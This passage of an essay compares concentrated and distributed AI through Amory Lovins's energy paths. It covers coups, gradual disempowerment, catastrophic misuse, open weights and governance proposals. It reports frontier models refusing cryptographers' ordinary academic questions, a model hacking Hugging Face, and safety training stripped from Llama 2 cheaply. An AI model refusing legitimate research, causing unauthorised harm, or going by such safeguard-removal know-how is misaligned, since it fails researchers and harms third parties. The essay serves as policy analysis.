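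These safeguards have weaknesses too. In a real crisis, both sides usually claim to be defending the constitution, so an AI system would have to judge which orders were legal. Giving more people access to the strongest systems also increases the number who could misuse them. The scenario also assumes that AI can replace most soldiers and officials, which it cannot do yet. METR's finding that models lack judgement on open-ended research suggests this may take some time, although a plotter might need obedience more than judgement.

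### Could people lose power without a coup?

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues describe a slower process in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Companies serve people partly because they need workers and customers, and governments do so partly because they need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want. People have often used one institution to correct another, as when voters make a government regulate companies. Kulveit and colleagues fear that this will fail if people's influence over all institutions declines together.

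This can happen without anyone planning it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* likewise describes dangers that arise from the way AI fits into society, even if no single system behaves badly. Spreading ownership would not prevent it. If ten thousand small firms compete, each may have to replace its bookkeepers with AI because the others are doing so, while a monopolist could afford to keep its staff.

One objection is that people can have political power without doing paid work. Pensioners do little of it, yet governments in rich democracies try hard to please them because so many of them vote. But other people in those countries still work, pay taxes and serve in the army. No modern government has ruled a country while needing almost nobody's labour, so the example does not show that votes would be enough to give people power in such a country.

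AI may also help people defend their interests. A trustworthy assistant could warn its user that a new law would weaken the courts, or explain how to object. People would then be less likely to lose power without noticing. Assistants would do less to protect people from the effects of competition, because an assistant that helps a firm survive by cutting jobs is doing what the firm's owner wants.

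Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make the strongest case for widely held AI in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), an essay series named after the resource curse. A government that lives on oil revenue has less need to tax its citizens, and so less reason to educate or listen to them. Drago and Laine fear that governments and companies with AI labour will similarly lose their incentive to invest in people. They recommend new protective technology to reduce the danger of AI catastrophes, so that governments have less reason to centralise control of AI. They also want developers to build AI that ordinary people control and that makes their work more valuable, and societies to strengthen their democratic institutions.

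This is close to Lovins's reasoning, since the choice of technology affects how much the powerful depend on everyone else. But the evidence behind the comparison with oil is disputed. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) tracked countries over long periods, some from 1800, and did not find that dependence on oil and minerals made them more authoritarian. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014 that oil did hinder democracy after the 1970s, when governments took over the industry from foreign companies and began to collect much more of the revenue. If Andersen and Ross are right, the harm depends on who gets the revenue. Norway already had strong democratic institutions when it found oil, and it has remained one of the world's most democratic countries.

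A model that everyone can download also gives nobody an economic advantage. If it doubles one bookkeeper's output, it doubles every other bookkeeper's too, and the price of bookkeeping falls. People who own such a model can earn a living from it only if they add something scarce, such as a client's trust or knowledge of a local trade. Drago and Laine's remedy therefore works best while AI still needs human help. If AI could do the whole job, income would go mainly to the owners of chips, energy and land, and people without them would depend on tax-funded payments from a government that no longer needed their work.

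### When is a small system enough?

Relative capability matters less once a system is good enough for the purpose. In 2025 France had about 290 nuclear warheads and Russia had more than 4,000 in its military stockpile. France could still deter an attack, because a few warheads that reached their targets would do intolerable harm. Many uses of AI have a similar threshold. Mozilla finds that either an open or a closed model will do for tasks that take a person less than eight hours. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that brought Anthropic annual revenue of more than $65 billion. Customers with such tasks can leave Anthropic even if its newest model is much better, which limits what Anthropic can charge.

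Small systems can also balance large ones when defence takes fewer resources than attack. In the example where the two sides have 71% and 29% of the strength, they would be equal if each unit of the weaker side's defence could stop about 2.4 units of attack. Repairing software can give defenders this kind of advantage, because a repaired flaw is closed to weak and strong attackers alike. Fasano and colleagues report that defenders used Mythos Preview, during its limited release, to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before attackers had a similar model. However, the defenders got this early access from a frontier company, which also chose who would have it.

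Defenders can use open models without anybody's permission. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. A critic in the same article, Papadatos, thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Both could be right about different defenders. Hugging Face employs many AI engineers, while a hospital may need months to replace a vulnerable machine, however good its AI model is.

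Exposing wrongdoing often takes less capability than committing it. It might take a frontier laboratory to give an assistant a subtle political slant, but a student with a laptop could run the regular checks that Velez and colleagues suggest. Small models could also help a local newspaper read thousands of pages of public contracts, but they cannot read what nobody has published. METR's study of AI research at Anthropic, for example, was heavily redacted, and small models could not recover the missing passages. Someone must also be able to act on what is revealed, as the members of South Korea's National Assembly could.

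Coordination is the hardest condition to meet. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that large groups often fail to pursue a shared interest, because each member gets the benefit whether or not they help. If a million customers could each save $20 by forcing a company to change its terms, few would spend a day organising the campaign. AI could reduce that day to a few minutes by drafting the complaint, finding other customers and comparing their contracts, though members could still leave even that work to others.

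To bargain, even a well-organised group needs something it can withhold. Customers can take their money elsewhere, as the users who wanted GPT-4o back could have done, and workers can strike while their employer still needs them. If a company or government can manage without a group's money, labour and votes, better coordination will help the group's members protest together but will not force either to negotiate.

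## Does spreading AI capability also spread the means of catastrophe?

A small AI system can protect its owner in a contest only if it is capable, but that capability can also make it dangerous. A model that can find flaws in its owner's software can also find them in a hospital's. Lovins never faced this tradeoff, because a better solar collector made its owner more independent without giving anyone a weapon.

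### Lovins's plan to stop the spread of the bomb

Lovins thought civilian nuclear power helped spread nuclear weapons, since reactors produce material for bombs and give governments a respectable reason to acquire it. He wanted the United States to announce that it would phase out its own nuclear power and stop supporting other countries' programmes. It would also put the money into a soft path, help any country that wanted to do the same, and treat civilian reactors, proliferation and its own arsenal as parts of one problem.

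He expected this to work because other governments were struggling to win public support for reactors and relied on the American example. He believed that for another five or ten years the United States could still go a long way towards controlling proliferation, and might even end it, though he admitted that nobody could be certain.

The United States never made the announcements. Its utilities stopped ordering reactors by the end of the 1970s, mostly for financial reasons, while other countries kept building them. Pakistan and North Korea later made bombs, using material from facilities that served weapons programmes rather than a large power industry. Lovins may therefore have overestimated both the influence of the American example and the importance of power stations.

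Unlike a solar collector, a general-purpose AI model contains useful and harmful abilities in the same file. If a model could help someone cause a catastrophe, giving everyone a copy would make people more independent but also put them in more danger.

### What if destruction became easy?

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

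Bostrom's main example is an alternative history in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from household materials. A government could try to ban physics research, but someone would rediscover the secret. It could confiscate the materials, but people would hide some. After a few cities were destroyed, most of the public would probably accept informers, police raids and constant monitoring. In reality, only nine states have nuclear weapons, and Bostrom thinks we were lucky that the materials for a bomb are hard to produce.

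Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. Three features of today's world would make it vulnerable: states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing serious crimes, countries cannot reliably solve problems together, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

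Punishment cannot deter someone who is willing to die, and persuasion would not help much either. Nobody knows whether a new weapon would let one person kill a million people or a billion, so nobody knows how many attackers it would take to cause a catastrophe. If one might be enough, Bostrom suggests that halving the number of potential attackers might cut the risk by only 5% or 10%.

He therefore considers surveillance. In his most extreme scenario, everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, AI analyzes the recordings in real time, and officers intervene when it detects something suspicious. He calculates that this would take less than 1% of world output if it cost $140 per person per year. He warns that such a system could protect despots from rebellion, and does not judge whether the benefits outweigh the dangers.

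Lovins used similar reasoning against a centralised technology when he argued that guarding plutonium would erode civil liberties. But guards can concentrate on reactors, fuel plants and the people who work there. If millions of laptops held a model as dangerous as plutonium, the government would have a reason to watch all their owners. Distributed AI could then lead to the concentrated state power that its supporters hope to prevent.

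Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, rather than anyone being able to buy a machine that makes it. Customers would depend on these companies, as ChatGPT's users depend on OpenAI to host the model, but the companies could refuse dangerous orders.

### A million small risks or five large ones

Suppose each of n holders of AI independently has a chance p of causing a catastrophe over the next ten years. The chance that none of them causes one is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

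| Number of holders | Chance for each holder | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 23% |
| 5 | 1% | 5% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | Almost 100% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 1 million | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10 million | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100 million | 1% |

A million holders who each have a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe are together much more dangerous than five holders who each have a 5% chance, even though each of the five is 50,000 times as risky as each of the million. But the answer depends heavily on numbers that nobody knows. The two groups would be equally dangerous if each small holder's chance were about one in 3.9 million.

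Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass murder if it were easy. But p is the chance that a holder both wants a catastrophe and manages to cause one. If one holder in a million wanted one and 1% of those succeeded, p would be one in 100 million and the total risk would be 1%. Lovins complained in 1976 that there was "no scientific basis" for calculating the likelihood of nuclear accidents, and there is none for calculating p either.

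Publishing open models does not close the frontier laboratories, so a world with a million small holders may still have the five large ones. With the figures of 63% and 23%, the combined risk from both groups would be 72%. Distribution would reduce the danger from large holders only if it took away some of their business or power, or made their mistakes less harmful.

The formula also assumes that the risks are independent. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an open model is capable enough to help somebody cause a catastrophe. If it is, each of the million holders has a one-in-100,000 chance of causing one; otherwise none of them can. The average holder's chance is still one in a million, but the chance of any catastrophe falls from 63% to about 10%. However, if the model is capable enough, about ten holders would succeed. Large holders may fail together too. If five developers relied on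 the same flawed safety method, and so all failed or none did, the chance of any catastrophe would be 5% instead of 23%. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* warns that when important institutions share models, failures may not stay isolated.

If society could stop 90% of attempts, the risk from the million holders would fall from 63% to 10%. Some of those holders would probably help with defence, and the formula doesn't account for that.

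Finally, the formula treats all catastrophes as equally bad. A lone attacker might release a disease, whereas a company or government with the best AI might seize power and keep it. Such a company or government can also do harm by accident. OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI later admitted it could have reacted sooner. The hack was far from a catastrophe, but it shows that a powerful model kept inside a company can still do harm outside it.

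### Did AI help novices in a laboratory?

The best experimental evidence on biology comes from a randomised trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They gave 76 of them the internet without AI, and the other 77 the internet plus the best models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone in a real laboratory on tasks that stood in for the steps of making a virus. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

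Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6%). The models sometimes gave wrong answers about which materials to use, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

AI still seems to have helped a little. In one task, growing cells, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Combining all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 2.6.

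The trial was too small to rule out a substantial effect on how many people finished. Hong and colleagues had expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. Because so few people in either group did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It also left out some of the hardest parts of a real attempt, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, so the tasks were easier than real misuse. The results are also weak evidence of how much AI might help a trained biologist.

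The trial tested only closed models, but its results also help in assessing open ones. The researchers used versions without safety classifiers, the separate programs that block dangerous requests, and anyone running downloaded weights can also leave these out. Open models lag closed ones by about four months on average, so models of roughly the same general ability were probably free to download by early 2026. Those older open models may therefore add only modestly to what novices can already get from the internet. Today's frontier models are much more capable, and the trial cannot show what will happen when open models catch up with them.

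### What can open models do now?

OpenAI tested GPT-OSS-120B, the open model in the accountants' office, more directly before releasing it in August 2025. Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI retrained it to be as capable as possible in dangerous areas of biology and hacking, to learn what a malicious user might achieve. The retrained model still performed worse than o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below its threshold for high risk. In biology, it was perhaps slightly better than other open models. OpenAI was assessing its own product, but it tested what a user could turn the model into, not only the model as released.

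AI's hacking skills have advanced faster. Barry estimates that downloadable models trail the leading ones in cyber skills by six to seven months. If that lag applied to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, anyone could download a model with similar skills by about the end of the year.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned in August that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). They expect AI to make advanced attacks cheaper, and hospitals and water treatment plants to be among the targets. The warning is a forecast, and several of the companies sell AI or security services, but it is still much more urgent than any warning the biology trial supports.

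The two fields also differ in how much an attacker needs besides the model. A hacker can test an attack on a computer within seconds and try again, while a biologist needs equipment, materials and manual skill, and an experiment may take days. So far, the evidence that open models spread dangerous abilities is considerably stronger for hacking than for biology, although a biological attack could kill far more people.

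### Can a developer take a model back?

A company that hosts its model can add a safeguard, shut out a user, withdraw the model or release only some of its capabilities. *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (Axios, September 2026) reported that OpenAI's Astra model had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI planned to release Astra widely but at first limit its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers.

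A company that publishes weights has no such options. It can't delete other people's copies, and if it trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, users can reverse that training. In 2023 Pranav Gade and colleagues removed the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. Users can also retrain a model for a good purpose, as Perplexity did when it removed the censorship from DeepSeek-R1.

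Publishing a model differs from other product launches because the developer can't change its mind later, as it could if it kept the model closed. Suppose each release has a 2% chance of including a dangerous ability that tests miss and users discover only later. That risk might seem acceptable for one release, but over 20 releases the chance of at least one permanent mistake would be 33%.

How long a mistakenly published model stays dangerous depends on what it can do. A model that can find flaws in today's software becomes less useful to attackers as people repair that software. Human bodies change much more slowly, so dangerous knowledge of biology could remain useful to attackers for decades unless medicine improved.

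Companies can lose control of closed models too. A thief who copies the weights has them permanently, and a company can withdraw a model only after noticing that something is wrong. Companies also withdraw access for reasons unrelated to preventing a catastrophe, as when OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT and Anthropic cut off Windsurf at short notice.

### Who should know that encryption is weak?

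A recent discovery in cryptography shows both the benefits and the dangers of this control. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview helped researchers improve attacks on two encryption-related algorithms. The researchers could safely publish details because the attacks did not affect any system in use.

On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) announced more serious findings in a joint statement with OpenAI. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They do not affect the newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which are designed to withstand quantum computers, and the companies say there is no immediate threat to the public.

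The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods. They are also strengthening the safeguards on their models so that nobody can use them to develop similar attacks. Both expect to move their own systems to the newer standards in the first half of 2027. Keeping the models private has given defenders time. If the companies had published the weights, attackers could have started searching for the same weaknesses at once, before banks and hospitals had replaced anything.

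It has also left a few people to make decisions that affect almost everyone who uses the internet. The companies have not named the vulnerable algorithms or said exactly when they found the weaknesses. They consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when, but outsiders cannot check whether they chose well.

Even the government's part in this is in dispute. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the Trump administration had asked the laboratories to pause their work on breaking encryption. It also reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. The article names no sources for these claims. VandeHei compares the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime", though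 he approves of it. Two days later, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reported that the agency disputed the reports of a pause, and the public cannot tell which account is right.

Restrictions on frontier models may already be hindering independent researchers. In *Un cri de cœur chiffré*, the cryptographer Paul Grubbs (2026) writes that these models have begun to refuse his colleagues' ordinary academic questions, including some that the same models would have answered a few weeks earlier. He accepts that the safety concerns are legitimate, but fears that the restrictions could let the NSA stifle public research in cryptography, which he says it has tried to do at various times over the past half-century. A researcher with a good open model could continue working without needing anyone's permission.

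*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) takes a position between these. Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography and co-founded a company that sells encryption products, supports delaying the disclosure of dangerous discoveries. But she opposes slowing the research itself, arguing that cryptography becomes trustworthy by surviving attempts to break it, and that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside "a handful of AI laboratories". Two companies found weaknesses separately, which supports her second point.

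Withholding the methods was probably the right decision, since publication would have helped attackers long before most organisations could change their systems. But withholding them helps only until others make the same discoveries, and only if organisations replace their old encryption in the meantime. The companies' power to decide who may study cryptography with their models could last much longer.

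### More dangerous than what?

Supporters of open models have two main replies to the argument from catastrophe. In a 2024 article, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argued that what matters is marginal risk, the risk that open models add to what people can already do with closed models, search engines and other tools. They asked researchers to describe the threat, then establish how large it was without open models and how well existing defences worked. Only then could researchers estimate how much risk open models added, how easily society could defend against it, and how uncertain the answer was.

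They found that most misuse studies at the time had skipped some of these steps. For example, a study might show that a model could supply dangerous information without checking whether the same information was easy to find online. The test can count against open models as well as for them. In early 2024 they judged that open models added little risk in hacking but considerable risk from faked sexual images of real people, for which defences were poor.

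Hong and colleagues' trial meets the main requirement because it compares people who have AI with people who have the internet. The 2024 hacking assessment is out of date because models have improved so much since then.

The test also has a weakness when developers apply it to one release at a time. Suppose each new open model makes an attack 20% more likely to succeed than the previous one did. Every developer could truthfully say that its model added little, but after six releases the attack would be about three times as likely to succeed. Regulators should compare each new model with a fixed starting point as well as with the model before it.

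In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread through society gradually, as electricity did. They prefer reducing the harm when somebody misuses dangerous capabilities (resilience) to trying to keep those capabilities away from most people (non-proliferation).

They doubt that non-proliferation can work for long, because the cost of training a model of any given ability keeps falling and more people can do it. They also think non-proliferation makes society fragile, because if everyone relies on a few companies to contain dangerous models, nobody may be prepared when one escapes. Restrictions also reduce competition and concentrate power.

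Their alternative is to defend the places where harm occurs. A request to a model for a persuasive email doesn't reveal whether the user is selling shoes or stealing passwords, but an email service can examine the sender, the links and the number of copies sent. Tools that find software flaws have long helped defenders, who can use them before a product goes on sale.

Resilience works well where defenders can make repairs quickly. In biology, it would include screening DNA orders, detecting outbreaks early and producing vaccines faster. These measures would also help against natural diseases, so they are worth having regardless of AI. But a single failure could be far worse than a stolen password, and vaccines take months to develop and distribute. Bostrom's argument is strongest against resilience in cases like this, where one successful attack is enough for catastrophe and protection is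 much harder to build than the weapon.

The economist Robin Hanson questioned whether the world is moving in that direction. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a reply to an early version of Bostrom's paper, he wrote that he had yet to see a data series showing that small groups were becoming able to do more damage, whether with guns, germs or computers. He also worried that planning around very unlikely extremes leads to bad policy. His point about data is fair, but a black ball would by definition be new, so past data showing no such trend could not rule one out.

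### Which evidence would change the answer?

A larger version of the biology trial would help most. Researchers would need roughly 300 people in each group, about four times as many as Hong and colleagues had, for a good chance of detecting a doubling of the completion rate from 6.6%. They should test the best open models of late 2026, without safeguards, and include some people with biological training. A doubling would strengthen the case for keeping such models closed, especially if trained people benefited most. If AI still made little difference, the case for restricting open models on biological grounds would be much weaker.

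Researchers could measure losses from hacking in the year after an open model matches Mythos Preview. A sharp rise at hospitals and small firms, which are slow to fix security flaws, would strengthen the case for non-proliferation. Stable or falling losses would support Narayanan and Kapoor's position, particularly if defenders had used open models.

Further accidents like the one at Hugging Face, thefts of closed weights, or evidence that officials had used secrecy to block harmless research would also weaken the case for leaving dangerous models with a few companies. The case would be stronger if the companies eventually published their cryptographic findings and independent experts agreed that the delay had been necessary. If the companies also published the discovery dates they are now withholding, and an open model then found the same weaknesses, everyone could see how many months of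 protection the secrecy had provided.

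## Must a society choose between the two paths?

Lovins called the two paths "mutually exclusive" and urged the United States to choose soon, because money and effort spent on the hard path could put the soft one out of reach. If AI works the same way, people who want capable systems of their own have a reason to oppose frontier systems, even ones that do no direct harm. But if small systems depend on large ones, stopping the large ones would hurt the small ones too.

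### How one path could close off the other

Lovins was concerned with what a country commits itself to, not with whether a reactor and a solar collector can work in the same country. He named pairs of projects that compete for the same money and skills: roof insulation and Arctic gas, efficient cars and offshore oil, cogeneration and nuclear power. A soft path also needs its parts to arrive together, and he feared that a country busy with reactors would starve it into "garbled and incoherent fragments". He also thought the hard path would change institutions and values in ways that made the soft path harder to imagine.

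Lovins also thought time was short. Earlier energy transitions had relied on cheap fossil fuels, and the remaining oil and gas could support one more. If the country used them to build reactors and plants that make gas from coal, its new energy would cost the equivalent of $25 to $120 a barrel of oil. The country might then fall into what he called a "capital trap", in which the energy industry needs so much capital to maintain itself that the country cannot afford to change course again.

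He did allow that some equipment suits both paths. A coal-fired boiler could heat a neighbourhood's hot-water tank at first, and solar collectors could heat it later.

All three groups of reviewers in Simard's report rejected the claim that the paths exclude each other. The Energy Research Group wrote that hard and soft technologies "can and must co-exist", and that someone could consistently want both to keep existing power stations and to save energy. Donovan, Hamester and Rattien pointed out that even a complete switch would take a long time. They expected a mixture, because anything else would require more agreement than any society had ever achieved. The University of California group thought that combining the paths might allow soft technologies to work on a national scale. They added that Lovins's arguments against large plants were a reason to explore other paths, but did not show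 which one to take.

The reviewers were right that the two kinds of equipment can coexist. Rooftop panels have spread in countries with reactors, and German solar owners send most of their electricity to the shared grid. Lovins's claim about money is harder to judge, because the United States never built the hundreds of reactors he expected to absorb its capital.

### Do frontier systems starve small ones?

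The two paths compete most clearly for memory. Data-centre AI chips use a fast, stacked kind that, according to Micron, takes about three times as much silicon wafer per gigabyte as ordinary computer memory. When the factories are full, each extra gigabyte for a data centre therefore displaces about three that could have gone into laptops and desktops, which helps explain why Micron stopped selling to consumers. New factories will relieve the shortage but take years to build.

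Nvidia's accounts show how quickly a supplier's priorities can change. In the year to January 2022, it earned $12.5 billion from gaming, mostly from the kind of graphics cards that can also run local models, and $10.6 billion from data centres. Three years later, it earned $11.4 billion from gaming and $115 billion from data centres. Gaming revenue had fallen only about 9%, so data centres had not replaced the household market. But when chips are scarce, Nvidia has a strong reason to supply data centres first.

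Researchers have also moved to industry. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *Science* in 2023 that about 70% of new AI PhDs went into industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. This leaves universities with fewer people who could build a public model. However, some of those researchers went to companies that publish their weights, such as Meta, and some of the money that went into large data centres also paid for models that anyone can download.

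So far, frontier AI has made small systems more expensive to run but has not excluded them. It is also less likely than a power station to lock a society in, because a power station can last 40 years and companies usually write off AI servers after five or six. A society that buys the wrong chips this decade can buy different ones in the next. The power plants and 30-year leases will outlast the servers, but so will downloaded weights.

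### What small models learn from large ones

Small models also get much of their ability from large ones through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. DeepSeek measured the benefit in January 2025, using two copies of a Qwen model with 32 billion weights. It trained one copy on problems by rewarding correct answers, and that copy then solved 47% of the problems in a 2024 mathematics competition. It trained the other on worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a model about twenty times as large, and that copy solved 72.6%.

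A model that learns to copy another model's answers doesn't always gain its abilities. In 2023 Arnav Gudibande and colleagues trained small models on ChatGPT's replies. Human raters thought the small models' replies were nearly as good as ChatGPT's, but tests of factual knowledge showed that the models had mostly learned its style. Models probably learn more from worked solutions than from finished replies. Since 2024 OpenAI has shown users only summaries of its models' reasoning, partly for competitive reasons.

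Frontier companies therefore have some control over how closely others can follow. Anthropic argues that Chinese laboratories have kept up by distilling American models and evading export controls on chips. It argues that the United States and its allies might "lock in a 12-24 month lead" by preventing both. Anthropic would gain commercially from such a lead, and small holders who use Chinese open-weight models would fall behind as well. If capability doubles every four months, a 24-month lead would make the leader 64 times as capable as its followers, compared with about twice today.

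AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* puts the American lead over China at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. Chinese companies would no longer have better American models to distil or new American algorithms to use. They would make four to eight months of progress in twelve, which is between a third and two-thirds of their present pace. These are rough judgements, but they suggest that followers would slow down considerably without leaders to learn from, though they would not stop.

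Lovins's soft technologies could in principle replace large power stations altogether, but small AI models would improve much more slowly without large ones. The large models do not have to be closed. DeepSeek, for example, published R1's weights and let anyone train other models on its answers. People who run small models still need someone to keep building large ones and sharing their capabilities, so it matters a great deal who runs the large systems and on what terms.

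### One project or several?

The most centralised proposal would replace competing laboratories with a single project. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues for a partnership between the US government, its democratic allies and the leading companies. He expects training a frontier model to become too expensive for all but the richest companies and states. That leaves three options, which he ranks on seven qualities. He puts the allied project first on legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding a race and resistance to misuse. He considers a purely national project more secure, and private projects the most feasible because they already exist.

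Belfield concedes that a national project would be "a significant concentration of power" that leaders could use to undermine democracy. He expects allies to reduce this danger, because they would want information and could withdraw their money, chips or staff. But he expects the US government to make the final decisions, have the best access and host the data centres. In a later phase the project would absorb the remaining private and national projects, and chip-makers might eventually sell their best chips only to it. An ally that left at that point would have no other frontier project to join.

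He discusses a stronger protection in a separate proposal on chips. A large training run could start only after every party had approved it cryptographically, so each ally would have a veto. He also admits that his proposals would be much less compelling if it became practical to spread training over many places.

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from the research organisation Forethought, reaches a different conclusion. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The paper considers how merging the Western AGI projects would affect racing, security and the concentration of power. Western companies would no longer race each other, but China might speed up in response. A single project would have fewer systems to protect and more money to protect them, but it would also be a more tempting target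 for thieves.

The effect on power is clearer. A merger would remove the rivals who have both the expertise and the motive to expose wrongdoing, and the merged project would have less reason to sell its best models to the public. Governments could require it to let many companies adapt its models and compete to sell them. Forethought doubts that such rules would last, because it is easier to abandon a rule than to ignore a competitor. Forethought is very uncertain, but its best guess is that centralising would do more harm than good.

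A related Forethought article, *AGI and World Government*, considers a case in which AI progress becomes extremely fast. The first project to build AGI might then decide what happens to everyone else. It could publish its weights or hand them to elected leaders, but nobody could force it to. The scenario is speculative, but it shows how much outsiders would have to trust a single project.

Competing laboratories give customers alternatives and can improve one another's conduct. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls this improvement a "race to the top". Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them. Those companies then usually took more interest in the practice. But he admits that a leading company has more of this influence, and that being ahead also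 speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic draws its rivals into a race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, and that its safety standards are still far too low.

### Access by law, by public ownership and by waiting

A government could leave the laboratories in private hands but require them to serve everyone on fair terms, as American telephone companies have had to do since 1934. The law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman proposed such rules for AI in 2024. A rule like this might have protected Windsurf when Anthropic cut off most of its access to Claude. It would need exceptions for dangerous uses, and whoever defined the exceptions would gain some of the power that the provider had lost. Courts or politicians can also remove the duty, as an appeals court did in January 2025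 when it struck down the federal rules that made American internet providers treat all traffic equally. Customers would also still send their data to someone else's machines.

Public ownership goes further. In September 2025 the Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL, with the national supercomputing centre, released Apertus, a language model with versions of 8 billion and 70 billion weights. They published the training data and code as well as the weights, so anyone with enough chips can repeat the work. Training the larger version on 15 trillion tokens took roughly 13 times as much computing as Covenant-72B, the model that volunteers trained over the internet. On general language tests, the larger version roughly matched a Llama model that Meta had released 14 months earlier.

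The gap in equipment is much larger. Alps, the Swiss supercomputer that trained Apertus, has about 10,800 Nvidia chips comparable to H100s, and Britain's public Isambard-AI has about 5,400. Together they have about 1% of the compute that OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. Scientists also use both machines for climate and medical research. A public model can give schools, courts and small firms a system that no company can withdraw, but at this scale it won't offset the power of a frontier laboratory. A much larger programme might, but it would also give the government that paid for it a powerful system of its own.

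Developers can also keep their newest models closed and publish older ones. In August 2025 xAI released the weights of Grok 2.5, its best model of the previous year, under a licence that forbids using it to train other large models. The delay gives defenders time to repair the flaws that a model can find, and gives researchers time to discover dangerous abilities before the weights are released and can't be recalled. But delay works only until somebody else builds a similar model. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages between February and November 2019, and two computer science graduates published their own version in August, before OpenAI had finished. A one-year delay would also leave small holders well behind in any contest.

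### Buterin's defensive technology

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the blockchain network Ethereum, tries to make small holders safer without making everyone equally powerful. In a November 2023 essay he proposed "d/acc", which means speeding up technologies that make defence easier than attack, such as better vaccines, air filtering, secure software and tools for checking claims. The "d" can stand for defence, decentralisation or democracy, and "acc" stands for acceleration. He prefers tools that work without a central authority deciding who deserves protection. A filter that removes viruses from a classroom is more like Lovins's solar collector than most AI models are, because it protects the pupils whoever released the virus and is no use as a weapon.

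Buterin doubts that rivalry alone would keep AI systems in balance. More than 70% of the computers that validated Ethereum's transactions once ran the same program, and its share fell below 45% only after people in the network campaigned for alternatives. He fears that the strongest AI could improve itself too quickly for such a campaign to work.

In January 2025 he therefore added a fallback in case making people legally liable for harm proved too weak. Large-scale AI chips would stop unless three international bodies signed a weekly approval. Each approval would cover all such chips or none, so a government couldn't switch off its rivals' chips and keep its own running. He thought this could cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two in an emergency. The plan needs a lot of central co-ordination for a programme that favours decentralisation, and somebody would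 have to get every chip-maker to comply. But the three bodies could only stop the chips, not use them, so others would have less reason to seize that power.

| Arrangement | Who can cut off access? | Who can stop a dangerous system? | Who could seize control? | What do small holders still depend on? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One national or allied project | The project and its leading government | The same government | That government's leaders or the project's staff | The project's willingness to share |
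| Several competing laboratories | Each laboratory, for its own models | Each laboratory, and a regulator if the law allows | A laboratory that pulls far ahead, or a government that takes one over | Continued rivalry, and somebody publishing weights |
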